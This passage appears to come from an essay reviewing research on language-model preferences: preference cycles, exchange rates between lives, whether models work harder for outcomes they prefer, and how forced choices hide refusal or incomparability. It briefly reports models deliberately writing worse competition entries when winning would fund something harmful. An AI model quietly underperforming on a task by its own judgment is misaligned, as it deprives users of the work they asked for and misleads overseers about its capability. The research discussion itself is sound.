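|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, the model favours A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. In the reversed order, it favours B over A, C over B and A over C, which is the opposite cycle. The averages rank A first, B second and C third, although the model does not follow that ranking in either order.

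Mazeika and colleagues also average over the two orders of the options, though not over severity. Averaging over order is reasonable if the model has a ranking and a separate habit of favouring one letter, because it cancels the habit. But Wasson and colleagues' result shows that an orderly average does not establish that the model has a ranking.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may draw on several rankings. They tested seven models with public weights and found inconsistencies that no single ranking with random errors could explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one OpenAI model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of rankings often predicted such choices better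 than a single ranking did.

If that is right, a measured rate might not match any of a model's answers. For example, if a model values all lives equally in half its answers and values one Japanese life at a hundred American lives in the other half, the average on a logarithmic scale is ten to one.

Chawla and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency when models judged which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Half-lives are comparable, so these inconsistencies do not show that the goods are incomparable.

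Another test is whether improving an option makes a model choose it more often. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and produced seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. Sixteen model configurations compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A series of seven versions passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. On average only 59.5 per cent of the series passed, and the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, reached 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

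Reasoning before answering helped some models a good deal, raising GPT-5.4 Nano's pass rate from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent. Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off to read the probabilities of the first word, so their results may understate how consistent the models are in ordinary use.

The pass rates were lowest for religion and personal freedom and highest for outcomes about life and species. Someone who thinks religious goods are incomparable with others might expect this, because a model forced to choose between options it could not rank might choose arbitrarily. Ajayi and colleagues suggest instead that the models are reproducing disagreements in their training texts, but forced choices cannot show which explanation is right.

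### What a model will work for

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would try harder when their work could bring about an outcome they consistently chose over others. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about lives saved, animals saved and political policies, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts, for a supposed competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Sometimes the model ranked that outcome high, and sometimes low.

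Other language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Excluding ties, the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Telling a model to make an effort improved its work in 25 of the 28, so the judges could detect better writing. Models wrote no better even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than they did for a competition with no stated prize.

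The experiment doesn't prove that the models have no preferences. A conscientious translator might also do equally good work whichever charity her client supported, and still care which one got the money. The models did write worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so the promised outcome could affect their work.

Other evidence suggests that the choices carry over to some behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' advice about donations matched their measured preferences. An exchange rate between lives may do the most harm in advice, because a person could follow the advice without knowing that the rate had influenced it.

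When a model picks B over A in a questionnaire, no lives or money are at stake. The fitted rate predicts its answers to similar questions and perhaps, in some settings, the advice it gives. To find out whether a model would actually trade lives for money, researchers would have to give it a budget and a decision to make.

### The answer that the question leaves out

Suppose a researcher asks Hana, who refused a million dollars to end her friendship with Lucy, whether she prefers the friendship or the money, and lets her answer only A or B. She will choose the friendship, and the researcher will record that she ranks it higher, even if she agrees with Raz that neither is better. If she agrees with Anderson, she will want to say that the question makes no sense, but she can't give that answer either. A forced choice therefore removes the one answer that a believer in constitutive incommensurability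 would expect from a friend.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have gaps in its preferences. But they measure completeness by how confidently a model chooses, and a model that has to choose has little opportunity to reveal a gap. The nearest thing to a refusal in their data is a model that always picks the option labelled A, even when the options are swapped. Averaging over the two orders gives each option a 50 per cent chance, which the fitted model treats as equal utility. If the options were friendship and a million dollars, the result would be that they are equal, the one answer that Raz and Chang both reject.

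They defend this reading with an example. Asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. It chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000, so its answers clearly depended on the options. But someone who could not rank the car and $3,000 might also take $10,000 and refuse $1,000. An offer of $3,050 would have been more revealing, because an extra $50 should settle the choice if the car and $3,000 were equally good.

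In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority in a conflict. The models could choose one value or answer neutrally, by saying that the two should have equal weight, that it depends, or that they could not decide. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 per cent for the most decisive model to 100 per cent.

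Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions also made the other answers more informative. The researchers compared each model's ranking of the values with its forced choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once it could answer the abstract questions neutrally, apparently because many of the forced answers to those questions had been close to guesses. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they took a side too rarely to produce a stable ranking.

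These neutral answers are weak evidence of incomparability. "It depends" is a sensible reply to a general question about privacy and truthfulness, since a witness in court should weigh the two differently from a doctor talking to a patient's employer. The same option covers cases where a model cannot decide. The study also included no questions about money, lives or friends.

A neutral answer also doesn't show that a model respects a good. A company that wants to keep its chatbot out of political arguments may train it not to take sides, and the chatbot might then be as neutral about tax rates as about friendship. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse difficult ethical choices or say they are picking at random, and their statistical model treats both as a coin toss. That may be a good way to predict the next answer, but it would misdescribe Hana's refusal to sell Lucy, which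 isn't random.

### Telling refusal from indifference

A better test would let the model say that the options are equal, that neither is better and they are not equal, that it needs more information, or that it will not compare them. Its choice among these answers would not be enough, because a model can use the words without behaving accordingly. The researcher should also change the offer and see what happens. If a model is neutral between a close friendship and $1 million, these changes would help to show why:

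| Reason for the neutral answer | The offer rises by $1,000 | The model learns more about the case | The offer falls to $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference: the two are equally good | Chooses the money | May change its answer | Chooses the friendship |
| Indecision: it lacks information | Probably stays neutral | Chooses one | Chooses the friendship |
| Incomparability: neither is better and they are not equal | Stays neutral | Stays neutral | Chooses the friendship |
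| Refusal: it will not compare them | Stays neutral | Stays neutral | Stays neutral |

The third row follows the two-careers example, in which the options are incomparable only if neither is too poor. Raz's friend belongs in the last row, because he thinks friends must not rank a friendship against money at all. This test would not distinguish incomparability from parity, because in both cases a small improvement to one option doesn't make it the better one.

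Two further changes to the questions would help to show whether a model is neutral because it was trained to avoid controversy. A model that is neutral only because a subject is sensitive should also refuse to say whether it is worth spending a dollar to save a mosque from burning down. And if the million dollars were the salary for a job in another city, a model that had refused in the way Raz describes should give ordinary advice, while one that is generally reluctant to take sides should still refuse.

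The examples would have to be new, because models may have learned from the books and articles in which Raz and Chang discuss selling friends, and could repeat the expected answers. Ajayi and colleagues' method already does much of what the test needs, because it improves an option step by step. The steps would have to be small, and the model would need more than two possible answers.

Models do not always work toward the outcomes they choose in a questionnaire, so the test should also include a decision with consequences inside the task. For example, an assistant that manages Hana's email could find the billionaire's offer in her inbox. If it had refused to compare friendship with money in the questionnaire but replied to the offer by asking for two million, the questionnaire would have been a poor guide to its behavior.
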